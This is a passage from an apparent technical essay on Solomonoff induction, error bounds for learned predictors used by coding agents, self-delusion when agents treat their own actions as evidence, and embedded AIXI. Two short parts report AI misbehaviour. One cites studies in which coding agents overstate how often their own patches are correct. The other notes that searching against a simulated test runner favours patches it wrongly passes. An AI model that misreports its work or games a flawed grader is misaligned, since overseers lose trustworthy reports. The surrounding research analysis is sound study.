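Young has since criticised this line of research, including the paper with Witbrock, for leaving out training. Solomonoff induction predicts the continuation of one sequence, whereas a language model learns from a large set of separate documents. If the documents were joined end to end, the predictor would also learn patterns in their order, such as alphabetical sorting. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* avoids this by averaging over universal computers and using the whole data set to update the weights in that average. As the data set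 grows, the average excess error per document goes to zero.

Wan and Mei make a stronger claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), and they support it with a construction, which Zenil and colleagues reconstruct. It relies on arithmetic coding, a technique that turns any predictor into a compressor. If a model gives a text a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the text gets a code of about 500 bits. Combine that code with the information needed to decode it, and the result is a program that prints the text. It is therefore one of the programs in Solomonoff's sum. Adding up the weights of a whole family of such programs gives a computable quantity M̄, which satisfies

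M̄(x) ≤ M(x)

where M(x) is the universal mixture's probability for the text x. A better language model produces shorter codes and so raises M̄.

This part of the argument is correct, but it applies to every computable predictor. Even a predictor that gives each bit a probability of one half yields a valid family of programs, in which the code is as long as the text. Also, a lower bound on the probability of whole texts does not limit errors in predicting the next symbol. Suppose M gives the text so far a probability of 2⁻²⁰ when followed by 0 and 2⁻⁴⁰ when followed by 1. Solomonoff's prediction is then almost certainly 0. If M̄ gives these two continuations 2⁻⁵⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁹, both values satisfy the inequality, yet M̄ predicts 1 with a probability of two thirds.

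Wan and Mei fill this gap by assuming that M̄ is already close to M for the text so far, which is most of what their argument was supposed to establish. Their later version makes this assumption explicit. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction on these terms and treat it as compatible with their own view, because the link to Solomonoff induction comes from the assumption and the added coding machinery, not from low log loss alone.

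### Digit streams as a test

One can also test a text-trained model on the output of random programs. A 2025 experiment did this with several sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, using 10,000 sequences from an approximation of the universal distribution, written as zeros and ones separated by commas. The GPT-2 models had no special training for the task, yet they did almost as well as a transformer trained on such sequences, and far better than statistical models that predict each bit from the last few.

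Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, although they may have been slightly better on long sequences. If models moved steadily towards the universal mixture as they learned to predict text better, the trend should be clearer. But the experiment took a week, and the specialised transformer had about a tenth of the training steps that Grau-Moya and colleagues used. The experiment is reasonable evidence that text training transfers to program-generated data, but only weak evidence about the effect of scale.

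Zenil and colleagues ran a larger test on 26 checkpoints, or saved versions, of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. To get a mixture they could compute exactly, they defined a set of 177,591 rules that generate streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some rules repeat one digit, some repeat a block of two to five digits, and the rest compute each digit from the previous one or two. It takes 3.58 bits to specify "output 1 forever", 6.17 bits to specify "repeat 01", and 20.43 bits to specify a rule that uses the last two digits. Each rule is weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so the simplest rules weigh about 117,000 times as much as the most complex.

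The 3.32-bit criterion comes from adding the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code to this mixture. The KT code predicts each digit from how often that digit has occurred so far, and ignores the order of the digits and the complexity of whatever produced them. If a mixture gives the KT code a weight of 0.10, the ceiling from the flaky-test example means that the mixture's total log loss can exceed the KT code's by at most log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits.

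Every checkpoint fell more than 3.32 bits behind the KT code on its worst stream of 24 digits. The smallest shortfall was 4.5 bits, from a model with 27 billion parameters. The median was 36.5 bits and the largest was 128. Guessing blindly among three digits loses about 38 bits over 24 digits, so the median model lost nearly that much in addition to the KT code's own loss.

These are poor predictions, but the criterion doesn't test for Solomonoff induction. The universal mixture weights the KT code by the length of its program on the chosen computer, and on most computers that program will be much longer than three bits, so even an exact Solomonoff predictor isn't guaranteed to pass. The KT code itself passes with a shortfall of zero, although it doesn't take complexity into account. Zenil and colleagues partly concede the first point, acknowledging that a model that fails at 3.32 bits might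 still stay within some larger constant.

A longer test is more informative because the universal mixture's shortfall against any computable code must eventually stop growing. On streams of up to 256 digits, the shortfalls of the three checkpoints nearest the bound levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits, while those of three others kept growing. This is evidence against the view that those other three models approximate Solomonoff induction, though a 256-digit test can't show that the growth never ends.

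The results are harder to interpret because the test discards any probability a model gives to outputs other than the three digits, as much as 83% in one case, and rescales the rest. The three checkpoints that levelled off also gave the most probability to other outputs.

The test has a more basic limitation for agents, because it measures only next-token probabilities and leaves out everything an agent can do before it commits to an answer. A coding agent given such a stream could write a short program that lists all 177,591 rules, discards those that don't fit, and computes the exact mixture. It could then get the right answer even if its model were bad at predicting digits. Zenil and colleagues distinguish Fable and Astra, the frontier systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, from purely statistical language models on the grounds that they also construct and run explicit programs. The results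 do apply to the many steps where an agent relies on its model's immediate expectation, such as whether a command is worth running. Even there, they may be less relevant because command output resembles the training text much more than random digits do.

### Predicting well and weighting by length

Much of the dispute comes from conflating a model's ability to predict program-generated data with a tendency to weight programs by their length. Length weighting mostly affects early predictions, before the evidence has ruled out many programs. Zenil and colleagues' set of rules is simple enough that this effect can be calculated. The table gives the probability that the next digit is 0 under their length-based weights and under equal weights for every rule.

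| Digits so far | Weighted by length | All rules weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 48% | 33% |
| 0101 | 98% | 99.9% |

After two digits, the length-weighted mixture already gives the most weight to "repeat 01", while the other mixture gives the three digits roughly equal probability. After four digits, the two make nearly the same forecast. Both will therefore score well on a test that mostly measures predictions made after plenty of evidence.

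Giving shorter rules more weight doesn't always improve prediction. In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues picked 48 rules from a set of 11,250, showed several predictors the first 16 bits of each rule's output, and scored them on the next 64. A mixture of the rules that fitted the first 16 bits got 65% of the next bits right when shorter rules had more weight, and 75% when all had equal weight. A small transformer trained only on the same 16 bits got 54%, close to chance. Having the right rule in the mixture helped most. The experimenters had chosen equal numbers of rules from four families, so short rules were not especially common among the 48, and favoring them could do little to improve predictions.

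They also tried to measure the weighting inside the 26 checkpoints. A model scores 0 if its losses depend on a rule's length as the length-weighted mixture's do, and 1 if they don't depend on length, like the KT code's. In one family of models, the score fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, which would suggest that larger models had learned to favour short programs. In another, it rose from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. When they put a space after each digit, one model's score went from 2.47 to −1.74. They conclude that they have not shown an effect of scale in either direction, which seems right, since a measure this sensitive to spacing can't establish what prior a model has.

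Ozelim and Zenil separate accuracy from closeness to Solomonoff induction more cleanly, and they test frontier systems. In each task, a model sees a few inputs with the outputs that a hidden program gave, and has to predict the output for a new input. The researchers listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a tiny universal machine and used them to compute the exact length-weighted prediction for each task. The best models answered up to 92% of the tasks correctly. Yet of the 46 model configurations with available probabilities, 45 were further from the exact prediction than random typing. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the exact prediction.

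An overconfident model can pick the better answer and still have the wrong probabilities. For example, it might give an answer 99% when the evidence supports that answer at 60% and another at 40%. This matters when a coding agent has to decide whether to check something. Reading the log before editing the code is probably worthwhile at 60% confidence and probably not at 99%.

The models were also less consistent than the exact predictor. As they saw more examples, they lost about one correct answer for every two they gained. The exact predictor lost one for every nine it gained, and always regained it.

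The prompt told the models that one fixed program had produced the examples, but didn't describe the machine or the prior. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from a different but reasonable prior over programs. To allow for this, Ozelim and Zenil use a bound that holds for any prior. If a Bayesian mixture loses more than 10 bits on the output of a deterministic program, it must have given that program a prior weight below about one in a thousand. The models lost more than 10 bits on 86.7% of 23,998 sequences. This doesn't rule out a length-based prior, because specifying 13 instructions from a set of five takes about 30 bits, and the sequences were too short to show whether the losses would stop.

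In *SuperARC*, an earlier test from the same group, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues found that models predict number sequences less accurately as the sequences become more complex. This result can be hard to interpret because a Solomonoff predictor would show the same pattern, as its error limit also rises with complexity.

There is fairly strong evidence that models can predict program-generated data well, including models that never trained on such data. There is no comparable evidence that any language model weights programs by length on a machine chosen in advance. The guarantees for Bayesian mixtures require only good prediction, provided someone has measured how far the model's predictions are from those of some mixture that gives the true environment reasonable weight. Solomonoff's prior matters for guarantees that cover every computable environment, including those unlike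 anything in the training data.

### A bias that the data cannot supply

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a theory of generalisation needs universal induction whether or not current models approximate it closely. They consider functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range. Given f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, the obvious guess for f(0) is 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But the rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits the three observations and gives f(0) = 9. The same number of functions fit the data for each of the 19 possible values of f(0), so there is no reason to favour 0 without a prior preference among the functions.

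A learner also cannot get its first such preference from experience. Suppose it has already solved a hundred problems, and the simple rule was right in every one. The sequence of problems is itself a function, and for each possible next problem, equally many continuations of the sequence fit the past. Learning how to learn therefore faces the same obstacle as learning, both in Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks and in pretraining on text.

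Their proposal is to favour programs that are short for a learner that already has certain information. They call that information its vantage point and write it as q. This changes what counts as simple. The licence notice that takes thousands of bits on a bare machine takes only a few if the learner has a copy and can point to it. Let M^q be Solomonoff's predictor with access to q, and let μ_p be the predictor that some program p defines. For any data x, the two total log losses satisfy

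L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant

The term MI^q(p : x) is the information that p contains about x beyond what q provides. A rival can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code includes some of the answer. A program with the hidden test cases written into it would meet this condition, but someone without access to those cases could write it only by luck.

The theorem makes no assumption about where the data come from, and it justifies preferring short programs better than an appeal to simplicity does. The old question of which computer to choose becomes the question of which q to choose. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that q is the learner's own vantage point, which it doesn't choose. Sterkenburg's objection still partly holds, because a generous enough q makes almost any predictor count as simple.

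Whether real networks have this kind of bias is a separate empirical question, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. A random setting that fits the data is therefore more likely to compute a function that is simple in this sense. Narrow networks are related to short programs but not equivalent to them. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general and what it means for practical training methods.

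The inequality's direction also limits its use to an agent. Suppose q includes the weights of the agent's own language model. A very short program for M^q can then specify the model by pointing to those weights, so M^q can never do much worse than the model. But the theorem doesn't limit how much worse the model can do than M^q.

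## What approximation costs a predictor and a planner

Suppose training brings a model close to an ideal mixture ξ, so that its average log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. This approximation gap is summed over a whole sequence or episode and averaged over tasks in their training proportions. The error bounds given so far hold for the exact mixture. In October 2026, Li and Teng worked out how far these bounds carry over to a learned predictor, and Suwandi extended their analysis to an agent that chooses its own actions.

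### One task and the average task

Let S be a predictor's total squared error in an environment μ. At each step it adds up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible symbol. (For bits this counts both 0 and 1, which doubles the figure of about 7 given earlier for a 20-bit environment.) If μ has prior weight w, the exact mixture's error is at most ln 2 · log₂(1/w). For a predictor ρ with gap η, Li and Teng prove

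S(μ, ρ) ≤ (e ln 2 / (e − 1)) · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The constant in front is about 1.097, so the division by w matters more. The table gives the bounds for a task with a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) and a gap of 0.01 bits.

| Quantity | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture's error in this task | ln 2 · log₂(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Learned predictor's error in this task | 1.097 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w) | 11,520 |
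| Learned predictor's extra error, averaged over all tasks | ln 2 · η | 0.007 |

The last two rows are compatible because the average gives this task a weight of one in a million, so an error of 5,000 on it adds only 0.005 to the average.

The average bound holds because a mixture's forecast is the weighted mean of the tasks' forecasts. The average squared distance from the tasks to ρ is therefore the average squared distance from the tasks to the mixture plus the average squared distance from the mixture to ρ. Only the second term is due to approximation, and it is at most ln 2 · η. This limit also implies that tasks in which ρ's forecasts differ from the mixture's by a total squared error of 100 or more can together have at most 0.00007 of the prior weight.

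Squared error can't exceed 2 per symbol, so any predictor meets a total bound of 11,520 on sequences shorter than 5,760 symbols. A coding agent can easily read more output than that in one session, if each token counts as a symbol.

### How a small gap can hide a large error

Li and Teng build a predictor whose error is the size of the η/w term, so the term is not just a weakness of the proof. They use a prefix that is rare in training but certain in one environment. For example, a build tool might print a particular 20-bit serial number and then zeros forever. If the tool has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ and no other environment in the mixture starts with that serial number, the mixture also gives the serial number a probability of 2⁻²⁰.

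1. After reading the serial number, the exact mixture has ruled out every other environment and predicts the zeros with certainty.
2. Let ρ copy the mixture everywhere except after this serial number. There, for the next N symbols, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability.
3. In a training sequence with this serial number, each of the N altered predictions costs one extra bit. Such sequences turn up with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the average cost is N · 2⁻²⁰ bits, and a gap of 0.01 allows N = 10,485.
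4. Someone who uses this tool sees the serial number every time. Each altered prediction then adds (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½ to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240.

Another of their theorems lowers the upper bound for this case from 11,520 to about 7,900, so the worst case lies between 5,240 and 7,900.

The same thing happens in the universal mixture for infinitely many environments. For any m, there are 2^m strings made of m ones, a zero and then m arbitrary bits. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at least one of these strings has no program that short. Let an environment print that string and then zeros forever. No program much shorter than the environment's produces the string, so the mixture gives it a probability at most a constant factor above the environment's prior weight. The construction therefore applies, and the error grows in proportion to η ·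 2^K, where K is the environment's complexity, whereas the exact mixture's error grows only in proportion to K.

Each of these environments needs its own altered predictor, so the theorem doesn't imply that a single predictor fails in all of them. The average bound rules out a predictor that fails badly on much of the prior. The theorem also doesn't imply that a trained network concentrates its errors in this way, but training only weakly favors removing such errors, since correcting all 10,485 predictions would lower the average loss by only 0.01 bits. Zenil and colleagues found large losses on random digit streams in most language models. These streams may be a real example, because human text contains few of them.

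### Tasks that are more common in use than in training

People rarely use a model on tasks in exactly their training proportions. Suppose no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. Li and Teng compare the learned predictor with a mixture that has the right proportions for use, and show that its average extra error is at most

ln 2 · (√log₂C + √(C·η))²

If C is 1, this is the average bound. If all use falls on a single task, C is 1/w, which gives the figure of 7,900.

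Most practical cases fall in between. Suppose a company uses its coding agent only on programs for industrial controllers, and this family of programs made up a thousandth of the training data. With η still at 0.01, the bound is about 28, however rare each individual program was, because the bound depends on the whole family's share. If the developer raises that share to a tenth, the bound falls to about 3.2, while the bound for the original mix of tasks rises only from 0.007 to about 0.17. This supports targeted sampling and replaying old data during fine-tuning, provided the model reaches the same η on the new mix, which is not guaranteed.

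The theorem also changes the effect of switching universal computers. The switch adds a fixed number of bits to the exact mixture's total loss, but for a learned predictor, C can be as large as 4^c, where c is the most the switch changes any environment's complexity, in bits. If c = 10, C can be about a million, and a gap of 0.01 again permits an error in the thousands.

A developer can also change the training objective. If the training tasks can be sorted into categories, the developer can minimise the extra loss in the worst category, so that rare categories no longer depend on their share of the data. Alternatively, training on the square of each sequence's log loss penalises rare disasters more heavily. This replaces the η/w term with its square root, but also adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Here η measures the excess in the squared objective.

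### When the agent chooses where it goes

An agent's actions help determine which histories it meets. A task can therefore be common in the training data although the agent's way of handling it is rare there. Suwandi calls the policy that generated the training data the behaviour policy, and measures coverage with a factor κ: the largest ratio, over all histories and next actions, between how often the deployed agent gets there and how often the behaviour policy did. If the behaviour policy ran a command in one episode in 100 and the deployed agent always runs it, κ is at least 100. The error bound for a single task becomes

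S ≤ 2 ln 2 · (log₂(1/w) + κ·η/w)

With w = 2⁻²⁰, η = 0.01 and κ = 100, this is about 1.45 million.

The two kinds of rarity multiply only when the agent's history identifies the rare environment before the rare action. Suppose every repository has a reset command, which behaves unusually in one repository in 1,000, and the behaviour policy ran it in one episode in 100. If a configuration file identifies the unusual repository before the agent runs the command, this situation occurred in only one training episode in 100,000. A gap of 0.01 then allows a forecast 1,000 bits worse than the mixture's. If nothing identifies the repository beforehand, the agent's history looks the same as in any other repository. That history occurred in one training episode in 100, so the forecast can be at most 1 bit worse.

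Whether a forecast incurs the full penalty depends on how much evidence about the task the agent has beforehand. If the reset command's output reveals the unusual repository, the forecast of that output avoids the full penalty, but later forecasts don't. Suwandi adds a rare action to the rare-prefix construction to prove that some environments do incur the full product. This holds for infinitely many computable environments within one universal mixture, and a computable predictor can have errors this large over a suitable finite horizon.

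Collecting more data on a rare task raises w but does not lower κ. To lower κ, the data must include episodes in which the agent acts differently. If a fraction γ of the training episodes followed some policy from start to finish, κ for that policy is at most 1/γ, whether or not those episodes went well. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this approach. It trained a model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, using about 497,000 logged runs from five agent models, and kept the crashes and timeouts, which made up 59% of the runs.

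### From forecast errors to lost reward

For an agent, errors matter only if they change what it does. Let the reward for an episode lie between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the tests pass at the end. Choose a threshold c, and call a situation poorly covered if the agent reaches it more than c times as often as the behaviour policy did. Let δ be the probability that the agent enters such a situation at some point in an episode. Suwandi proves that for any policy, the expected reward under the learned model differs from the expected reward under the mixture by at most

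δ + √((ln 2 / 2) · c · η)

With c = 10, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the square root is about 0.19 and the bound about 0.24. Reducing η a hundredfold would cut the square root to about 0.02, but the 0.05 would remain, because low loss on the training distribution is no evidence about inputs outside it.

A planner compares policies, so it can misjudge both the best one and the one it picks. With the same figures for both policies, it can lose up to 0.47. If the best plan under the mixture passes the tests 90% of the time, the learned planner is only guaranteed to pass them at least 43% of the time.

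Suppose a planner chooses from a finite list of policies, the best policy beats every inferior one by at least 0.2, and κ is at most 10 for all of them. The planner is then certain to pick a best policy if η is below 0.0029 bits. This guarantee doesn't cover near-ties, and halving the possible loss requires reducing η to a quarter of its value.

These are guarantees about the average over environments. Suppose a test fails either because of the code or because of the clock setting, with equal probability, and the agent can make only one edit. Both edits have an expected reward of ½, so an arbitrarily small forecasting error can decide between them. The average reward stays the same, but in a repository where the setting was at fault, the agent may go from certain success to certain failure. (Suwandi uses a case like this to show the limits of a rule for deferring to a mentor.)

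### A planner finds the branches where its model is too optimistic

One wrong forecast is enough to produce the worst case for a planner. Suppose the coding agent plans 20 steps ahead with two possible commands at each step, which gives about a million sequences. All but one of them fix the bug half the time, and the model predicts this correctly. The remaining sequence works a quarter of the time, but the model predicts three quarters. If the behaviour policy chose its commands at random, it almost never tried this sequence, so the gap is less than a millionth of a bit. Yet the planner picks this sequence every time and fixes the bug a quarter of the time instead of half. In Suwandi's version, the mispredicted sequence repeats a single command, so a plan can be simple to describe and still be almost absent from the data.

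The opposite error, wrongly expecting an untried command to fail, leads to the mild form of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic trap. This error can occur even when the gap η is exactly zero, if the behaviour policy never ran the command either.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows how much the location of a model's errors can affect planning. In a small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects changed around it. The experimenters added noise to a perfect model, either mostly to the irrelevant objects or mostly to the agent, key and door. With two models whose total errors differed by 1%, the agent's success rates were 97% and 37%. Because the experimenters chose where to put the noise, the result doesn't show how often such differences occur. But *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern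 in models that predict which parts of a larger system a code change will break. The better a model ranked pairs of candidate changes, the less the chosen change tended to fall short of the best candidate (a correlation of −0.93). A standard accuracy score for the predicted breakages was less strongly correlated with that shortfall (−0.56).

There is good evidence that coding agents overestimate how often their work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of the time attempt 100 software tasks and then estimate whether each patch was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% but predicted 73%, Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% but predicted 77%, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% but predicted 61%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested overestimated its success on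 1,140 short Python tasks.

Uniform optimism wouldn't mislead a planner, because adding the same amount to every forecast doesn't change their order. It is more worrying that the models could barely tell their good patches from their bad ones. Given one success and one failure, they rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those pairs came from different tasks, and ranking options for the same task, as a planner does, may be easier or harder. Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates, but GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so this would not have improved a planner's choices.

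The risk grows when a learned model replaces the real environment. *SWE-World* (2026) uses one language model to predict what a command would print and another to act as the test runner and issue the reward. Training or searching against these models favours any patch that the simulated test runner wrongly passes.

The obvious defence against prediction errors is to run the chosen option for real. In Ko and colleagues' system, 22% of predicted outputs disagreed with the actual ones. The agent therefore runs a program when the model's confidence is low. It also does so when the predicted score would be a new best, because an optimistic error would do the most harm there. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) also adds the real outcomes of a few top-rated proposals to the records its predictor reads, so that they better cover the kinds of proposals the planner favours.

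With such checks, some optimism can be useful. When Ko and colleagues gave uncertain programs a bonus in the planner's ranking, the mean result rose from the 38.6th to the 45.4th percentile of human competitors. A failed program in their system wastes only computing time. The same bonus would be dangerous for an agent that can delete a customer database, because it can't try the deletion before deciding whether to go through with it.

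### Why a low measured loss does not certify the gap

Every guarantee above assumes a known η, and nobody has established one for a deployed language model. A benchmark measures only the sum of η and the mixture's unavoidable loss, and the unavoidable part is unknown even for ordinary English. Claude Shannon's guessing experiments suggested that context beyond about 100 characters hardly helps to predict the next character. Scheibner and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language models to show that in many texts the loss keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. A model's loss gives only an upper limit on the true entropy, so it doesn't show how much a better predictor could reduce the loss.

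Comparing two models can show that the worse one has a large gap, but not that the better one has a small gap. For example, if one model's loss is 5 bits lower per episode than the other's on the same distribution, the worse model has a gap of at least 5 bits per episode.

The required precision is also extreme. If the environment's replies in one episode contain 10,000 tokens, a gap of 0.01 bits is a millionth of a bit per token, which is too small to show up in a loss reported to three decimal places. Rare situations may not appear in the test data. A test set of 100,000 episodes has only about a 9% chance of containing a situation that occurs once in 2²⁰ episodes. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen but didn't occur in its training data, the gap is infinite, and the test may not reveal it. Li and Teng avoid infinite gaps by measuring the gap in squared error,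 and prove that the part due to limited data then shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For text, this probability is so small that the result has no practical use.

Perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss per token, has all these problems too. It is also usually measured on general text, whereas η concerns the environment's replies to an agent's actions. Logs of human programmers don't quite fit either, because a programmer who fixes the clock setting straight away may have heard about the fault from a colleague. The choice of action then reflects information missing from the log, a case the theorems exclude. Scaffolding that discards part of the history also increases η by an amount that training can't remove.

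Direct tests on software give little reason to assume the gap is small. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, asked models to predict test outcomes, error types, memory use and running time for real repositories. All the models, including frontier ones, did only modestly well and were brittle. Some of their errors may reflect uncertainty that the ideal mixture would share, so even these results don't measure η.

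Suwandi proves that no fixed computable predictor can keep η bounded forever if the ideal is Solomonoff's mixture. The proof uses a sequence like Putnam's, built to contradict the predictor's forecast at every step. But the proven growth in η is proportional to that sequence's prior weight, which could be as low as about 2^−1,000,000,000 for a model that takes a billion bits to describe. The more practical obstacle is that nobody can compute the mixture to compare a model with it. Suwandi suggests using small test worlds with a finite set of tasks and known probabilities, where experimenters can calculate coverage and expected rewards exactly and η as precisely as needed. They could then check whether trained networks make the concentrated errors that the theorems allow.

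## Agents that predict their own actions and are part of their world

AIXI does not predict its own actions. Its mixture assigns probabilities only to percepts, and its calculation treats actions as free choices. A language model trained on transcripts, by contrast, learns to predict a programmer's commands in the same way as the error messages that follow them. A language-model agent acts by sampling a command from these predictions. The command then becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next, and the model may treat it as evidence about the world. This can be a serious mistake or a sound inference, depending on the situation.

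### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mistake with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. The records don't show what the expert knew. When the model has to act, it picks a box at random, because each box held the prize in half the records. If it picks box 1, it then predicts a prize with certainty, because the box the expert opened always held one, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

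The same problem arises with logs of programmers who fixed the clock setting after a tip from a colleague. A model trained on many such logs could guess that the clock is at fault, edit the setting, and then predict success as confidently as a programmer who had been told the cause.

In the box example, a single frog would reveal the error because the expert was never wrong, but noisier evidence can leave the error uncorrected. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time, and the other four pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model of this expert samples machine 3 and wins nothing.

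| Evidence used | Weight of "machine 3 is best" | Weight of each alternative | Probability that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% |
| The choice and the loss | 0.2 · 0.6 · 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 · 0.1 · 0.75 = 0.015 | 33% |
| The loss only | 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.2 · 0.75 = 0.15 | 8% |

If the model counts its own choice as evidence, playing machine 3 makes it more confident in machine 3, even when it loses. Each play multiplies the chosen machine's odds against any other by 6 for the choice, then by 3 for a win or by 1/3 for a loss. Even a loss therefore doubles the odds, so no run of losses on machine 3 can correct the error. In two of three simulated runs of 20 plays, the model spent most of its time on a wrong machine.

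### Treating actions as interventions

The remedy is to leave the choice out of the update, as in the last row of the table. Let θ be the hidden fact, such as which machine is best. After an action a and a percept e, the weight of θ is proportional to one of these products:

- conditioning on the action: w(θ) · π(a | θ) · μ(e | θ, a)
- treating it as an intervention: w(θ) · μ(e | θ, a)

An intervention is usually written do(a). This means the action came from outside the system the model describes, so it is not evidence about its usual causes. The model still updates fully on the percept. With this change, the model ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three simulated runs.

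AIXI already updates in the second way. In Suwandi's setting, the two products give the same result because the policy that generated the data, unlike the expert's, has no access to the hidden task. The factor π(a | θ) is therefore the same for every θ and cancels. Ortega and colleagues note that the two methods also nearly agree when the percepts already reveal the hidden fact, for instance when an error trace shows which line is faulty.

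A trained network produces its forecast in one pass, so nobody can delete one factor from it. Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training instead. After the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, but the episode continues from the model's own action. The model thus learns to imitate the expert without mistaking its own guesses for the expert's knowledge.

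This method requires an expert to be available throughout training. With a fixed collection of logs, an episode can't continue once the model's action differs from the recorded one. Switching to a log that contains the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may be different in that log. Even a collection of every possible sequence wouldn't solve the problem without some assumption about what the experts knew.

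Reinforcement learning avoids part of the difficulty, because the agent acts in a real environment and its reward depends on what its actions achieve. A policy that keeps its first guess despite contrary evidence should earn less reward, so training should discourage this behavior on the kinds of task it covers. This is a reason to expect less self-delusion in current coding agents than in models trained only on text. The evidence is weaker for the agents' forecasts, because the reward may not depend on them.

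Asking for success can cause a related delusion. Some methods put the desired outcome into the context, such as a note that all tests passed, and sample actions consistent with it. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the outcome is itself an action. In logs, success is probably more common when the fault was minor, so the note would serve as evidence that this fault is minor too, and the model would favour a quick fix.

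### A universal prior over the whole transcript

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's universal mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts and plans with the resulting forecasts. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent fails, but nobody had proved it.

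Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint mixture, which predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, can fail in a very simple environment that returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the mixture never settles on this rule, even though every percept has followed it. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero, so its total log loss grows without limit, whereas the total log loss of AIXI's mixture is at most a fixed number of bits. In the joint mixture, a program's weight also depends on how well it predicted the actions, so a program with the right rule for percepts can end up with less weight than one that predicted the actions better.

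The proof relies on an adversary choosing a sequence of actions that no program can produce. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so it remains open whether the agent fails in practice.

One positive result is that the universal mixture's forecasts converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the agent does, if they are rescaled so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. Without rescaling, they add up to less than 1 because the mixture reserves some probability for the sequence ending. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but they leave the question open. The positive result is the more relevant one for language models, because their next-token probabilities always add up to 1. But the mixture is incomputable, and the result gives no rate of convergence. Suwandi also notes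 that a good model of whole transcripts is not necessarily a good model of how the environment responds to actions.

The problem disappears if the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent. The agent's actions are then evidence only about its policy, and it forecasts percepts as AIXI does. But independence is a poor assumption when the agent resembles others in its environment.

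### Why AIXI cannot have AIXI in its world

AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose percept probabilities a program can compute, or at least approximate from below with estimates that never fall. AIXI itself is harder to compute than these environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that with an endless life, AIXI is not even limit-computable. A nearly optimal version is limit-computable, but no program can approximate it from below. So if two AIXIs play a game, each faces an environment that has no weight in its prior. The loss then has no upper bound, as in the flaky-test example.

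The missing condition is a grain of truth, which means that the agent's prior gives the true environment a positive probability. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced it in 1993 and proved that Bayesian players who meet it in a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose agent 2 adds agent 1's policy to its list of hypotheses. This changes agent 2's forecasts, and its best policy may change to one that isn't on agent 1's list. If agent 1 then adds that policy, agent 1's best policy may change too, and so on.

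Some small sets of strategies do contain a best reply to any belief about which member of the set the opponent is playing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Kalai and Lehrer. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates through some round t, which may be infinite, and defects forever after that round or after either player's first defection. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's t, some strategy of the same form is a best reply. But a player who considers only these strategies has ruled out almost every possible opponent. The set of all strategies rules out no opponent, but it is too large for any prior to give every member a positive weight.

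### An oracle that can answer questions about its users

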